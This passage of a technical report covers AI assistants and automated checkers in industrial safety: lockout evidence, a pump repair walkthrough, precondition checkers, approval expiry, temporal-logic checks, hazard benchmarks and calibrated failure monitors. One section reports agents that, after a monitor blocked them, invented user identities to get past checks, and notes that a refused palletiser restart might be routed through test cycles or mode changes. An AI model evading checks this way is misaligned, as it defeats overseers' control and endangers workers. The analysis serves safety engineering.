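|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is shut | Controller sent "close" | Switch on the valve's actuator reports "closed" | No flow, and no pressure building up beyond the valve |
| The motor has no voltage | PLC output is off | Screen shows "stopped" | Zero at the motor's terminals, on a meter tested before and after |
| The air has gone | Vent valve has the order to open | Valve symbol turns green | Zero on a working gauge attached to the hose itself |

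The middle column can be wrong even when its value comes from a real sensor. If a valve's stem snaps, the actuator can turn to the closed position and trip its switch while the valve stays open.

A reading from the control system can disprove isolation much more reliably than it can prove it. If the system shows current flowing to the motor, an assistant has good reason to tell the technician to stop. But a reading of zero current does not prove that the machine is isolated, because there may still be voltage at the motor's terminals, the sensor may have failed, or another supply may enter the machine at a point with no sensor.

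Even a correct reading can go out of date, because a software stop holds only until another operator presses start, an engineer loads a new program or an AI agent sends a command. According to J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, a power switch or emergency stop also usually interrupts only a control circuit. A padlock on the disconnect switch keeps the power off regardless of what the software does, and the person at risk holds the key. A database field marked "locked" doesn't give them that control, because anyone with the right permissions can clear it.

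An assistant should never record equipment as isolated when it only has evidence that the equipment has stopped. It can record that a named technician reported a lock on a particular switch and a reading of 0 volts at a particular time, which somebody else can check.

### Advice from an assistant that cannot touch the machine

In field service, a technician visits a customer's site to repair equipment they may never have seen. An AI assistant on their tablet works from their description, perhaps a photograph, and a collection of manuals. The technician carries out every step and can take measurements, but may rely too much on the advice and will only measure what they think to measure.

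The first risk is that the assistant gives correct instructions for the wrong machine. Two pumps with nearly the same tag number often stand side by side, and a single letter at the end of a model number can mean a different voltage or an added brake. A photograph of the nameplate helps, as long as the technician took it at the machine they are about to open.

A manual for the correct model can still be wrong for a particular machine. If the manufacturer has added a second isolation point since the assistant's edition was published, the old procedure will leave part of the machine live. The assistant should check that its edition matches the machine's serial number and say which edition it is using. It also needs the site's own lockout procedure. When outside contractors do the work, OSHA's rule requires both employers to inform each other of their lockout procedures, and a manufacturer's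 manual does not replace that exchange.

A language model that condenses a 12-step procedure into eight steps may drop the one that vents the pressure. The shorter version will read just as smoothly, so the technician has no reason to suspect a missing step. For isolation steps, it is safer to show the approved text word for word and let the model answer questions about it.

A model may also fill in numbers that a manual omits. For example, if the manual gives no waiting time for the capacitors to discharge, the model may supply five minutes because many other manuals do. The assistant should take such values from a document it can cite, or tell the technician that it has no documented value.

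The hardest error to catch is overlooking a second energy source that nobody has mentioned. Some motors contain a small heater, often on a separate circuit, that keeps damp out while they are idle. If a valve leaks, pressure from a neighbouring pump can push water back through the pump under repair and turn its shaft. Neither hazard would show in a photograph. OSHA's rule lets employers do without a written procedure only for machines that meet eight conditions, one of which is having a single energy source that people can readily identify and isolate. Seeing one cable in a photograph does not give an AI assistant enough evidence to assume that a machine meets this condition.

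### How well language models do on safety tests

The clearest scores for AI safety advice are for laboratory work. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tested 19 language and vision-language models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The tasks covered identifying hazards, assessing risks and predicting consequences. No model exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Proprietary models did well on the multiple-choice questions but showed no clear advantage on the open-ended tasks, which are closer to what a technician would ask.

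These scores may understate what current models can do, and results from a chemistry lab may not apply to a pump room. But 70% would be far too low for a job with several hazards. Suppose a pump has four: a main supply, a heater circuit, trapped pressure and hot liquid. If an assistant has an independent 70% chance of naming each one, it would name all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

Newer benchmarks come closer to testing the decision itself. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests whether a model recognises laboratory hazards and chooses safe actions at different levels of risk, from the point of view of whoever is doing the work. The paper notes that these hazards can be hard to see, as with transparent glassware. In industry, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) covers recommendations for maintenance actions, and *CAMB* (2025) covers civil aviation maintenance.

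*ADMITBench* (2026) evaluates whether a plant should accept a particular proposed action. A proposal must pass checks on the integrity of its record, the evidence for it, the understanding of the hazard, authority and procedure, and the predicted physical consequences. This suits isolation better than a test of general knowledge does, because a model can answer questions about pumps correctly and still propose opening one without evidence that it is isolated. The benchmark has only two profiles, both kept small so that others can replay each verdict against a fixed safety case.

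These benchmarks and Hitachi's accuracy test score an AI's answers, so they cannot show whether technicians get hurt less often. That would take a large field trial comparing injuries and near misses with and without an AI assistant. If one job in 1,000 normally led to a near miss and the assistant halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Injuries are rarer than near misses, so detecting the same proportional drop in injuries would take more jobs.

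### Replacing a pump motor: a worked example

A technician types that the motor on pump P-12 has seized and asks how to replace it. Before explaining how, the assistant asks the technician to photograph the motor's nameplate and type in the serial number. Both match the site's record, which lists a 400-volt three-phase motor whose only power supply runs through disconnect switch Q12.

The assistant then shows the site's approved isolation steps: shut down the pump, open Q12, close the valves on both sides of the pump, and put a personal lock on Q12 and each valve. It asks for the lock numbers, and the technician sends three. The assistant then asks them to press the local start button and return it to off, and they report that nothing moved.

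After the technician has opened the drain, the assistant asks for the pressure in the pump casing. The technician replies, "It's drained." The assistant answers that it needs the gauge reading, and gives no further step until the technician sends it. The reading is 0 bar.

The assistant asks for the voltage readings and reminds the technician to treat everything in the terminal box as live until the test is complete. The technician, who is qualified for electrical work, replies, "All dead." The assistant asks again for the numbers. The meter reads 231 volts on a known live source, then zero between each pair of the three main terminals and from each of them to earth. It reads 228 volts on two smaller terminals next to them, and 231 volts again on the live source.

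The record lists only one supply, which is locked off. The assistant replies: "Stop. Two terminals are live and the record shows no second supply. Keep your locks on, close the box if you can do so safely, and call the site's electrical supervisor." It may add that a heater circuit is a likely cause, but it gives no instructions based on that guess. The supervisor traces the wires to a breaker in another panel. The technician locks that breaker too and repeats the voltage test from the beginning, and somebody corrects the record before the next visit.

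An ordinary program should release each step only when the required values have been entered and are within limits. If the language model decides when to move on, an impatient technician may talk it into accepting "all dead". But the program can't tell whether the values are true, so a technician in a hurry could type in six zeros without opening the box. The lock on Q12 would keep the motor from starting, but the heater terminals would still be live when the technician reached for the wires.

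## Checking each planned step against the known state

The program that guided the pump repair held back each instruction until the technician had entered the required readings. A similar program can sit between an AI planner and a machine. Before sending each step to the machine, it compares the step's preconditions with the recorded environment state, and it blocks the step if any precondition does not hold. Researchers often call such a program a gate, but "checker" is clearer here because the palletising cell has a gate in its fence.

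### Preconditions and effects

Automated planning, a branch of AI, describes each action by its preconditions and its *effects*, the facts that the action makes true or false. For the palletising arm, "grip the box" requires the gripper to be empty and above a box. Its effects are that the gripper holds the box and is no longer empty.

Let σ be the set of facts that hold now. An action a may go ahead only if σ contains all of its preconditions. The state afterwards is:

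σ′ = (σ − facts that a makes false) + facts that a makes true

A plan is valid if each step's preconditions hold in the state that the earlier steps produce. If the gripper starts empty above a box, "grip, lift, place" is valid, but "grip, lift, grip" is not, because the gripper is already full at the third step. A valid plan can still be useless or dangerous, since the check covers only the facts listed for each step.

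### SAGE, a checker for household robots

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for simulated household robots whose plans come from a language model. The checker has about 250 lines of rules and makes no model calls. Its state has five fields: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. To pick something up, for example, the robot must have found it and have nothing in its hand. To put something into a container, the robot must have opened the container.

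The checker goes through a plan as follows:

1. Start from the initial state.
2. Take the next step and look up the rule for its verb.
3. If a precondition is missing, stop and report the step with a standard reason, such as "pick before find".
4. Otherwise, update the state with the step's effects and go on to the next step.
5. Accept the plan if every step passes.

On a small on-board computer this took 0.008 milliseconds per plan, while the language model needed several seconds to write one.

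Across four language models and 38 simulated tasks, the checker blocked 206 invalid actions before the robot attempted them. It also raised step success, the share of steps that the simulator accepts, by 0.107 for a planner that writes the whole plan at once. The gains for three more structured planners ranged from 0.016 to 0.081 and could have been due to chance. The simulator scored the steps independently of the checker's rules.

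Most of the rules check whether an action can work, although Bui and colleagues call the blocked actions unsafe. Reaching for a potato in a closed fridge, for example, usually fails without causing harm. None of the five fields records where people are, so a plan that swings an arm into a person would pass.

The rules also do little to check whether the objects in a plan are really there. In a harder test that combined several goals, 53% of the steps in SAGE's plans named an object absent from the list of visible objects, about the same as for the strongest rival. On a separate benchmark, the checker made small models' plans more valid but no more likely to reach the right goal.

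A program can also derive such rules from logs of which actions succeeded. Bui and colleagues recovered 14 of their 16 rules this way. A serious gap for factories is that these logs would never produce the rule that the cell must be empty before a robot starts, because the robot starts just as successfully with a person inside, so somebody has to write that rule by hand.

### Replanning after a failure

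SAGE divides each task into two to five sub-goals and records which steps belong to each. When a step fails, the language model rewrites only the unfinished steps in that sub-goal. The checker examines the new steps, and if they break a rule, the model gets one more attempt.

In tests with one deliberate failure per task, every method recovered every time, but SAGE averaged 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan. Making fewer calls also leaves less time for the surroundings to change.

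The published procedure returns the second attempt without checking it again. It also keeps the later sub-goals, even though it checked them against the end state of the old steps. In a factory, the checker should check the new steps and all remaining sub-goals before the machine moves again.

### A state built from predictions

After a failure, SAGE works out the current state by applying the predicted effects of the completed steps, without taking a new reading. If the prediction is wrong, the checker approves actions based on the wrong state.

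Suppose the palletising arm grips and lifts a box, and the box slips off during the swing. The controller accepted both commands, so the record still lists the gripper as holding a box, and "place the box" passes the check. If a worker then walks in to fetch the fallen box, the record still lists the cell as empty, because no step in the plan has "a person enters" among its effects.

The checker can rely on predicted effects only for facts that nothing but the robot's own commands can change, and only if those commands never fail. Few facts about a factory qualify. People can open gates, turn mode selectors and walk into cells without the planner receiving any signal, so the checker needs live readings of gate positions, selector settings and whether anyone is in the cell. It also needs sensor readings to confirm that the robot's own actions, such as gripping a part, succeeded. After a fault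 or a manual repair, the system should discard the predicted state and take new readings.

In *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026), a robot's planner may order one action that changes the world, and must then receive a new observation before the next action that depends on the world's state. If observation keeps failing, the system stops instead of relying on old images. This rule requires more model calls and slows the work. With the strongest model tested, the software completed 117 of 130 simulated tasks within five attempts, so it can still do useful work under the rule. The completion rate doesn't measure how many collisions the rule prevents.

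### What "unknown" should do

A checker must be able to mark each fact as true, false or unknown. A fact is unknown if its sensor has failed, its reading is too old or nobody has measured it. An unknown fact should block a command that starts a movement, just as a false one does. The fix depends on which value blocked the command, since somebody has to close an open gate but inspect a gate switch that sends no signal.

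A missing reading must never block a stop. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that rejects start commands when it cannot reach its database but lets properly formed stop commands through. The operator decides which types of command count as stops, so an AI system cannot avoid the checks by labelling a start as a stop. The operator has to classify commands by their physical result. For example, "stop the coolant pump" should not count as a stop if the reactor is still producing heat. Emergency stops bypass this checker and use their own path through the safety controls.

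### The age of an observation

Suppose a planner needs 4.6 seconds to turn a camera image into a command. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used for placing safeguards, a person covers 7.4 metres in that time. Someone who was well outside the cell when the image was taken could be beside the arm when the planner sends the command. Even if the planner took half a second, the person could move 0.8 metres.

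The age of an approval therefore has to count from the observation behind it. An approval issued a moment ago may rest on an image from five seconds earlier. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, use this definition in a rule that gives each approval an expiry time:

lifetime = margin ÷ recent rate of change, up to a fixed maximum

The margin is the distance between a reading and its limit. If a reactor is 10 degrees below its limit and its temperature has recently been changing by half a degree per second, an approval lasts 20 seconds, and if the reactor is already at the limit, the approval expires immediately.

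The researchers replayed decisions from five simulated software systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler, with a delay of eight control steps. Without the rule, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that had been correct when issued were wrong by the time of use, compared with 0 to 1.8% with the rule. An exact checker issued these approvals, so the errors came from the delay rather than from mistakes a language model might make. Some of the improvement may reflect a stricter rule that rejected more actions.

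The method suits temperatures and pressures, which usually drift towards a limit, though it can fail when a sudden change is faster than the recent average. It does not work for a gate, which stays fully closed until somebody opens it. Readings of things that change all at once need a short, fixed maximum age and another check when the machine acts.

Comparing times on two computers adds a further error. If their clocks may differ by up to ε and the maximum age is d, D'Agati and colleagues accept an observation only when:

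measured age ≤ d − ε

If the age limit is 500 milliseconds and the clocks may disagree by 50 milliseconds, the checker has to reject anything that appears older than 450 milliseconds.

Planning can also have a deadline. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fault-recovery system for process plants in which a safety fallback takes over if the language models find no acceptable plan within a set time.

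### A second check at the moment of action

D'Agati and colleagues measured what happens between the last check and the machine's response. An emulated controller ran a production line, executed commands every 10 milliseconds and copied its state to a database, which the checker read. In each trial, the researchers submitted a restart command and paused the line up to 200 milliseconds later, as an operator might to clear a jam. In a second series, they also ended the pause before the command took effect.

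| Where the last check took place | Commands that ran on a paused line | Commands that ran after a pause had come and gone |
|---|---|---|
| In the database copy only | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| In the controller: is the line running now? | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| In the controller: is the line state unchanged since the approval? | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The failures in the first row happened because the copied state lagged behind the line and a pause could arrive after the check. The share of failures depends on when the researchers triggered the pauses, so it is not an accident rate for real plants. A check inside the controller, in the same program cycle that starts the motor, avoids both problems for facts that the controller itself maintains.

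The second row shows why checking current values may not be enough. Somebody had stopped the line after the approval, but it was running again by the time of the check, so the command passed. The method in the third row uses a *version number*, a counter that goes up each time the state changes. The command includes the number from the approval, and the controller rejects the command if its own number has since increased.

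The counter must cover only the facts the command depends on. In a separate test, the controller also had three fast-changing variables unrelated to the command. With one counter for everything, the controller rejected 37% of valid commands when each variable changed 20 times a second, and all of them at 100 changes a second. With a counter for the line state alone, it rejected none of 800. Operators would probably switch off a checker that rejected every valid restart.

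The checker also depends on a complete list of preconditions. When a command's list left out the condition that the line must be running, the checker let the command through after every pause. Making the condition compulsory for all restart commands fixed this. These tests used software controllers, and the researchers do not claim that their system makes a machine safe.

A simple calculation shows the benefit of checking late. If changes occur at random at an average rate of λ, the probability of at least one during a gap of Δ seconds is:

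1 − e^(−λΔ)

Suppose people open a cell's gate twice an hour on average, and the cell restarts 20 times a day. If 4.6 seconds pass between the check and the action, somebody opens the gate in that interval about once every 20 days. Shortening the interval to 10 milliseconds reduces this to about once in 25 years.

But real changes are not random. In a production log that D'Agati and colleagues analysed, only 0.13% of decisions spread evenly over a machine's idle time were out of date after a minute, compared with 14% of decisions taken at the moment the machine became idle. A restart request after a fault also comes at a busy moment, so the risk for a palletiser is probably higher than calculated.

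### The palletising restart in full

The supervisor's request to restart the palletiser depends on the five facts listed at the start. In the table, "this cycle" means the PLC's current pass through its program, which takes 10 milliseconds here. The maximum ages are illustrative and do not come from a standard.

| Precondition | Source of evidence | Maximum age | If false | If unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
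| Nobody is inside | All personal keys are in the panel, the floor scanner is clear, and a person has looked behind the pallet and pressed reset | Keys and scanner: this cycle. Reset: until the gate next opens | Refuse and report which key or area is the reason | Refuse and send somebody to look |
| The gate is closed | Gate switch, through the safety relay | This cycle | Refuse and cancel the reset | Refuse and report a switch fault |
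| The load is secure | Vacuum sensor at the gripper, and a person's look at the stack | Sensor: 0.5 seconds. Look: until the arm moves or somebody enters | Refuse and keep people away from the load | Treat the load as loose |
| The fault is cleared | Jam sensor on the conveyor, and a named worker's report of what they removed | Sensor: 1 second. Report: until the next fault | Refuse and show where the jam is | Refuse and request an inspection |
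| The cell is in automatic mode | Contacts on the mode selector | This cycle | Refuse and find out who chose manual | Refuse and inspect the selector |

No row lists the assistant's own account of the cell as evidence. The assistant may pass on the worker's report but cannot supply the report itself. The safety relay enforces the gate and reset conditions separately, so they still apply if the checker makes a mistake.

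In the following run, the checker issues a permission that expires after two seconds. The PLC counts gate openings, and the count is at 17.

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The assistant reads the cell and begins to plan | All five preconditions hold |
| 4.6 s | The restart request reaches the checker | The checker takes new readings, which also pass, and issues a permission with the number 17 |
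| 4.7 s | A worker who has taken no key opens the gate to pick up a loose strap | The relay cuts motor power and cancels the reset, and the counter goes up to 18 |
| 6.2 s | The gate swings shut behind the worker, who is kneeling behind the pallet | The gate switch reads "closed" again |
| 6.4 s | The start command reaches the PLC after a network delay | The numbers do not match, so the PLC refuses the command |

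At 6.4 seconds, every key is in the panel, the gate is closed and the selector is at automatic. The pallet may hide the worker from the scanner. The permission is valid for another 0.2 seconds, so the expiry time alone would not have stopped the command. Only the counter and the cancelled reset show that somebody has opened the gate since the check.

The relay would have kept the arm still at that moment even without the counter. But if the PLC had stored the command and waited, the arm could have started as soon as somebody pressed reset. Refusing the command and letting its permission lapse prevents this. The assistant then has to make a new request, and somebody has to look behind the pallet again.

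### Rules over whole sequences

Some safety rules concern the order of events, which a check of the current state can miss unless it also keeps a history. *Temporal logic* is a notation for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, including G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". Two rules for the palletising cell could be:

G(arm moving → gate closed)

G(person enters → (arm stopped U reset))

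The first rule requires the gate to be closed whenever the arm moves. The second requires the arm to stay stopped from the moment somebody enters until a reset. In standard temporal logic, the "until" operator (U) also requires the reset to happen eventually, so a cell that shuts down for good after somebody enters would break the rule even though it is safe. A weaker version of "until" removes that requirement.

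Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, used temporal logic to test AI systems that plan household tasks. They first tested whether a model could translate a safety rule from English into a correct formula. They then checked its plans against the correct formulas, and finally ran its detailed actions in a simulator. These are the results for three of the models, in percent:

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that were safe and reached the goal | Simulated runs that were safe and reached the goal |
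|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4 | 87.7 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5 | 88.8 | 15.0 |

The last column comes from a different simulator and different tasks, so the drop does not exactly measure what goes wrong between plan and movement. Still, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best plans of the three models and by far the worst runs. Zhan and colleagues trace many of the unsafe runs to plans that leave out details, such as the coordinates of a movement, and to controllers that have no safety check of their own during the movement.

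The simulator test ran each task five times and combined the runs into a tree of possible outcomes. A program then checked whether each rule held on every branch. This can find violations but can't prove there are none. A task that breaks a rule in 45% of runs would still pass all five about one time in 20.

SENTINEL also leaves out rules with time limits, because the simulators do not model time accurately enough. Its notation can express that the arm stops after the gate opens, but not that it stops within 0.5 seconds. The maximum ages in the restart table are time limits too, so they would need a separate check.

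Using a language model as the judge avoids writing formulas, but in the same study the judge missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs. When the researchers sent results back to the planning system for correction, the formal checks raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the judge's comments.

### Wrong rules, wrong models and ways round the checker

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for AI agents. They concluded that each stage can fail, and that no existing approach guarantees that a whole task is safe.

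The rules a checker uses can be wrong from the start. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems into a standard notation for preconditions and effects. Its output followed the grammar in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models did much better in the SENTINEL test, though it used a different notation. A wrong rule is hard to notice because the checker still reports "no violation found". Engineers should therefore test each rule on cases with known answers, including some that it must reject.

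A correct rule can also approve a wrong action if the system's model of the equipment is wrong. For example, "Do not place a box unless the gripper holds one" allows the placing step after the box has fallen if the record still shows it in the gripper.

Enforcement can fail even when the checker correctly blocks an action. In one study in the review, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handled customer transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, the agents tried other routes, such as inventing user identities to get past a check. This is weak evidence about how often an agent in a factory would do the same, because it comes from a single study of office software and the reviewers give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

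At the palletising cell, an assistant whose restart request has failed might try a test cycle, a homing movement or a change of mode, any of which could move the arm. A checker attached only to the "restart" command would miss all of them. The restart preconditions should therefore apply to every command that can power the motors, and the assistant should have no access to commands it doesn't need.

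## Using AI models to recognise hazards and failures

A checker can block only what somebody has written a rule for. None of the five preconditions for restarting the palletiser covers a ladder that a contractor has left against the arm, or a strap caught in the gripper. A person walking past would probably notice either one. An AI model trained on a wide range of images might notice them too, and several research groups have measured how often such models do.

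### Three different tasks

A model that watches a machine may have one of three tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a fact about the scene | An image and a question, such as whether the gate is open | An answer, or the position of an object | Share of facts reported correctly, with misses and false reports counted separately |
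| Judge whether an action would be dangerous there | A scene, as text or images, and a proposed action | "Safe" or "unsafe", or a plan that avoids the danger | Share of unsafe actions flagged and of safe ones allowed |
| Notice that the robot's current action is failing | Live images, the robot's movements, or values from inside its policy | A score that triggers an alarm above a threshold | Share of failures caught, share of good attempts interrupted, and how early the alarm comes |

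A model can describe the ladder correctly and still approve the restart. It can also reason well from a wrong fact, such as approving the restart because it mistook the ladder for part of the fence. Camera detection of people, covered earlier, is an example of the first task, identifying what is in a scene.

### Judging whether an action is dangerous

Three recent benchmarks test the second task, and they differ in how much the model has to perceive for itself. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) supplies a complete written description of each scene. *SafeMind* (2025) combines a written instruction with a still picture. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of robots about to cause harm, so the model also has to warn at the right time.

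| Benchmark | Size | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeMind*, September 2025 | 5,558 samples | Seven, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Every model acted safely in fewer than 40% of cases on average |
| *HomeSafe-Bench*, March 2026 | 438 videos | Sixteen, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 | The best model gave a well-timed warning in 22% of videos |
| *CAPSafe*, October 2026 | 1,000 single actions and 243 planning tasks | Nine, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The best model flagged 99.2% of unsafe actions, but only 78.2% of its plans were both safe and successful |

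Newer models have come out since these tests, so current scores may be higher.

In CAPSafe, whether an action is dangerous depends on the state of the objects. Wiping a stove burner, for example, is safe only when the burner is cold. Gemini 3 Pro flagged nearly all the unsafe actions but also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. Planning was harder because the average scene contained 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. Some of this difficulty comes from the number of hazards alone, since a model that avoided each of 12 hazards 98% of the time, independently, would avoid all of them in only 78% of plans.

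Gemini 3 Pro also needed a lot of help to reach 78.2%. It received examples of safe plans and written safety guidelines, and it could revise its plan before carrying it out. With ordinary examples alone, it reached 35.8%. The guidelines summarised the hazards in the dataset, so they indicated roughly what to look for, which would not be possible for hazards that nobody had anticipated.

SafeMind shows a similar gap. Some of its instructions are harmless in themselves but dangerous in the scene shown, such as "turn on the microwave" when a cat is inside. GPT-4o avoided the danger in 19.1% of these cases. When the instruction stated a safety rule, GPT-4o followed it 89.7% of the time. The two groups contain different tasks, but the large difference suggests that these models were much better at following a written rule than at noticing a hazard the instruction didn't mention.

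An agent with three added safety checks and a store of 300 safety rules raised the average safety rate to 71.9%. The researchers derived those rules from 300 of the benchmark's tasks and tested the agent on the rest, so the rules were probably unusually relevant. GPT-4 judged the answers, so its errors also affect the scores.

HomeSafe-Bench, which tests models on videos, shows how hard it is to time a warning. A useful warning has to come after the robot is visibly heading for harm and at least 0.2 seconds before it is too late to intervene. InternVL3.5-8B, the best-scoring model, reported a hazard in 97% of the videos, but in 54% of them it did so before there was any sign of one. GPT-5.1 warned too early in 38%, at a useful time in 14%, and not at all before the impact in 29%. Every video contains a hazard, so a model that called everything dangerous would score 100% for detection. The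 test therefore doesn't show how often these models would stop a robot that was doing nothing wrong, though the many premature warnings suggest they often would.

Pu and colleagues also built a faster system, in which a small model screens the images and passes doubtful cases to a larger one. The system still took 3.1 seconds on average to respond, long enough for a person to walk 5 metres. They argue that its tendency to warn about 2.4 seconds early compensates for much of the delay. That may be true on average, but it doesn't help when a particular warning isn't early.

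Most of these scenes are simulated or generated images of homes. Industrial hazards can be quite different. For example, a picture of a pump doesn't show the pressure trapped inside it. LABSHIELD covers laboratories and ADMITBench covers proposed actions in a plant, but neither replaces tests in a robot cell or a warehouse aisle. Farag and colleagues suggest extending their method to industrial work. Models might do better in a fixed cell because it contains fewer kinds of objects than a kitchen, but household scores can't show whether they do.

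### Signals that a robot's action is failing

A vision-language-action model plans a short series of movements, carries out some of them and then plans again. In the tests for *FailureSpot* (2026), a policy called π₀ (pi-zero) predicted 50 movements at a time and executed the first five before replanning. An attempt at a task can go wrong at any point, for example if the gripper misses a box, drops it or freezes above it. A failure monitor scores each attempt as it proceeds, and the score should rise when something is going wrong.

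One source for that score is the policy's internal features, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving an image and issuing a movement. *SAFE* (2025) plotted these numbers and found that failed attempts at different tasks fell in the same region, which it called a "failure zone". A small network, trained on successful and failed attempts, turned the numbers into a score. In simulated tasks absent from its training, the best version gave a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing. Calculating the score added less than a millisecond.

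Another source is disagreement between sampled actions. The monitor samples several plans from the policy for the same image and measures how much the movements differ. Widely scattered plans suggest that the policy is uncertain. Producing ten samples instead of one made π₀ 1.5 times slower and a related policy 2.2 times slower. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation because it compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, which the policy produces anyway. Neither version will catch a policy that keeps sending the arm to the same wrong place, because its plans will be similar.

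*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a prediction of how the robot's planned movements will change the scene. One part of its monitor scores the current camera image, and a second part predicts the coming scene and scores it before the robot moves. The monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high. The first part takes about 10 milliseconds, and the second adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 milliseconds the policy takes.

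### Results on real robots

Liu and colleagues ran their monitor on a real robot doing three tasks and recorded its alarms without stopping the robot. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of good attempts left alone. If that average is 90%, neither share can be below 80%. A second published score deducts points for late alarms, and the difference between the two scores gives limits on the average time of the first alarm. The last three columns below are calculations from those scores.

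| Task | Balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Good attempts with a false alarm | Average first alarm in the failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack plates | 0.900 | At least 80% | At most 20% | 16 to 21% of the way through |
| Pick cubes | 0.800 | At least 60% | At most 40% | 16 to 27% of the way through |
| Fold cloth | 0.713 | At least 43% | At most 57% | 22 to 52% of the way through |

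In a 20-second attempt at stacking plates, the alarm would come after about three or four seconds on average. That leaves time to stop if the plate falls near the end, but not if it falls before the alarm. The policies also failed in 25 to 50% of attempts, much more often than a factory would tolerate.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, counted an alarm as early only if it came at or before the start of the failure, which an AI model had marked in the videos. On eight real-robot tasks, their monitor caught an average of 47.6% of failures early on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unfamiliar ones, across thresholds that gave false alarms in 0 to 40% of successful attempts. An alarm that went off at random at the start of attempts would score 20%, so the monitor's early warnings were only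 slightly better than chance on unfamiliar tasks.

An average is also a poor basis for a safety distance. A monitor that usually warns five seconds ahead but sometimes warns a second late has no worst-case response time for an engineer to enter in the distance formula.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal calibration* uses the scores of earlier successful attempts to set the threshold above which a failure score triggers the alarm. Suppose engineers record 99 successful attempts and accept false alarms in 5% of such attempts. In the simplest version, they take the highest score from each attempt, sort the 99 values from low to high and use the 95th as the threshold. If a new attempt succeeds under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. At most five of those places are above the threshold, so the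 probability of a false alarm is at most 5%.

Failure scores often change during a normal attempt, so the SAFE monitor uses a threshold that changes with time. It raises an alarm when:

sₜ > μₜ + hₜ

Here sₜ is the failure score at time t, μₜ is the average score of successful attempts at that point, and hₜ is a margin set by the calibration. The guarantee covers the whole attempt, so with a setting of 5%, at most one successful attempt in 20 should trigger an alarm at any time.

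The guarantee covers only false alarms. A broken monitor that gave every attempt a score of zero would meet it, because it would never raise an alarm, but it would also miss every failure. If two monitors each have a 5% false-alarm limit and either can raise the alarm, the combined limit can be as high as 10%.

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated for both kinds of error by using failed attempts as well as successful ones. Their method looks for a threshold that keeps false alarms below one limit and early detections above another, with 90% confidence in both. If it can't find one, it gives no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated trials, depending on the limits. This is useful because engineers learn before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

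Whenever the method gave a threshold, both limits held in every trial on familiar tasks. On the same tasks, a common form of conformal calibration met its false-alarm limit in only 57 to 71% of trials. One likely reason is that the usual guarantee is an average over many calibrations, so a single calibration can exceed the limit.

### When conditions change

The ranking argument works only if the new attempt could just as well have been one of the calibration attempts, a condition statisticians call *exchangeability*. New lighting, a different carton or a reworded instruction can break this condition by shifting the scores of good attempts. If those scores rise, the alarm goes off too often. The monitor also misses more failures if the scores of failing attempts fall, and its output does not show that the guarantee no longer holds.

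Podolinsky and colleagues' method no longer gives a guarantee on unfamiliar tasks, but it met the false-alarm limit much more often than the common method did. In the trials where it gave a threshold, it met the false-alarm limit 40 to 86% of the time and the early-detection limit 57 to 90% of the time. The common method met the false-alarm limit in at most 21% of trials.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the SAFE method on a real robot arm with clutter, new objects and changed lighting. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For π₀, SAFE scored 0.41, while predicting failure every time scored 0.73. The comparison favours constant alarms because more than half of the attempts failed and F1 gives no credit for raising no alarm during a successful attempt. Even so, 0.41 probably means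 that SAFE missed many failures.

Adding attempts with deliberately changed scenes and instructions to both the training and calibration data raised the score to 0.54. For a second policy, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms. A factory could similarly record attempts with winter lighting, torn cartons and dirty lenses, but this only helps with changes that somebody anticipated.

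Retraining the policy also changes the conditions, because it alters the internal features that the monitor reads. A threshold set for an earlier version of the policy may not suit the new one. A company that continuously retrains its robots would have to recalibrate the monitor for each new version and prevent the robots from running any version without a valid calibration.

### The case for and against learned monitors

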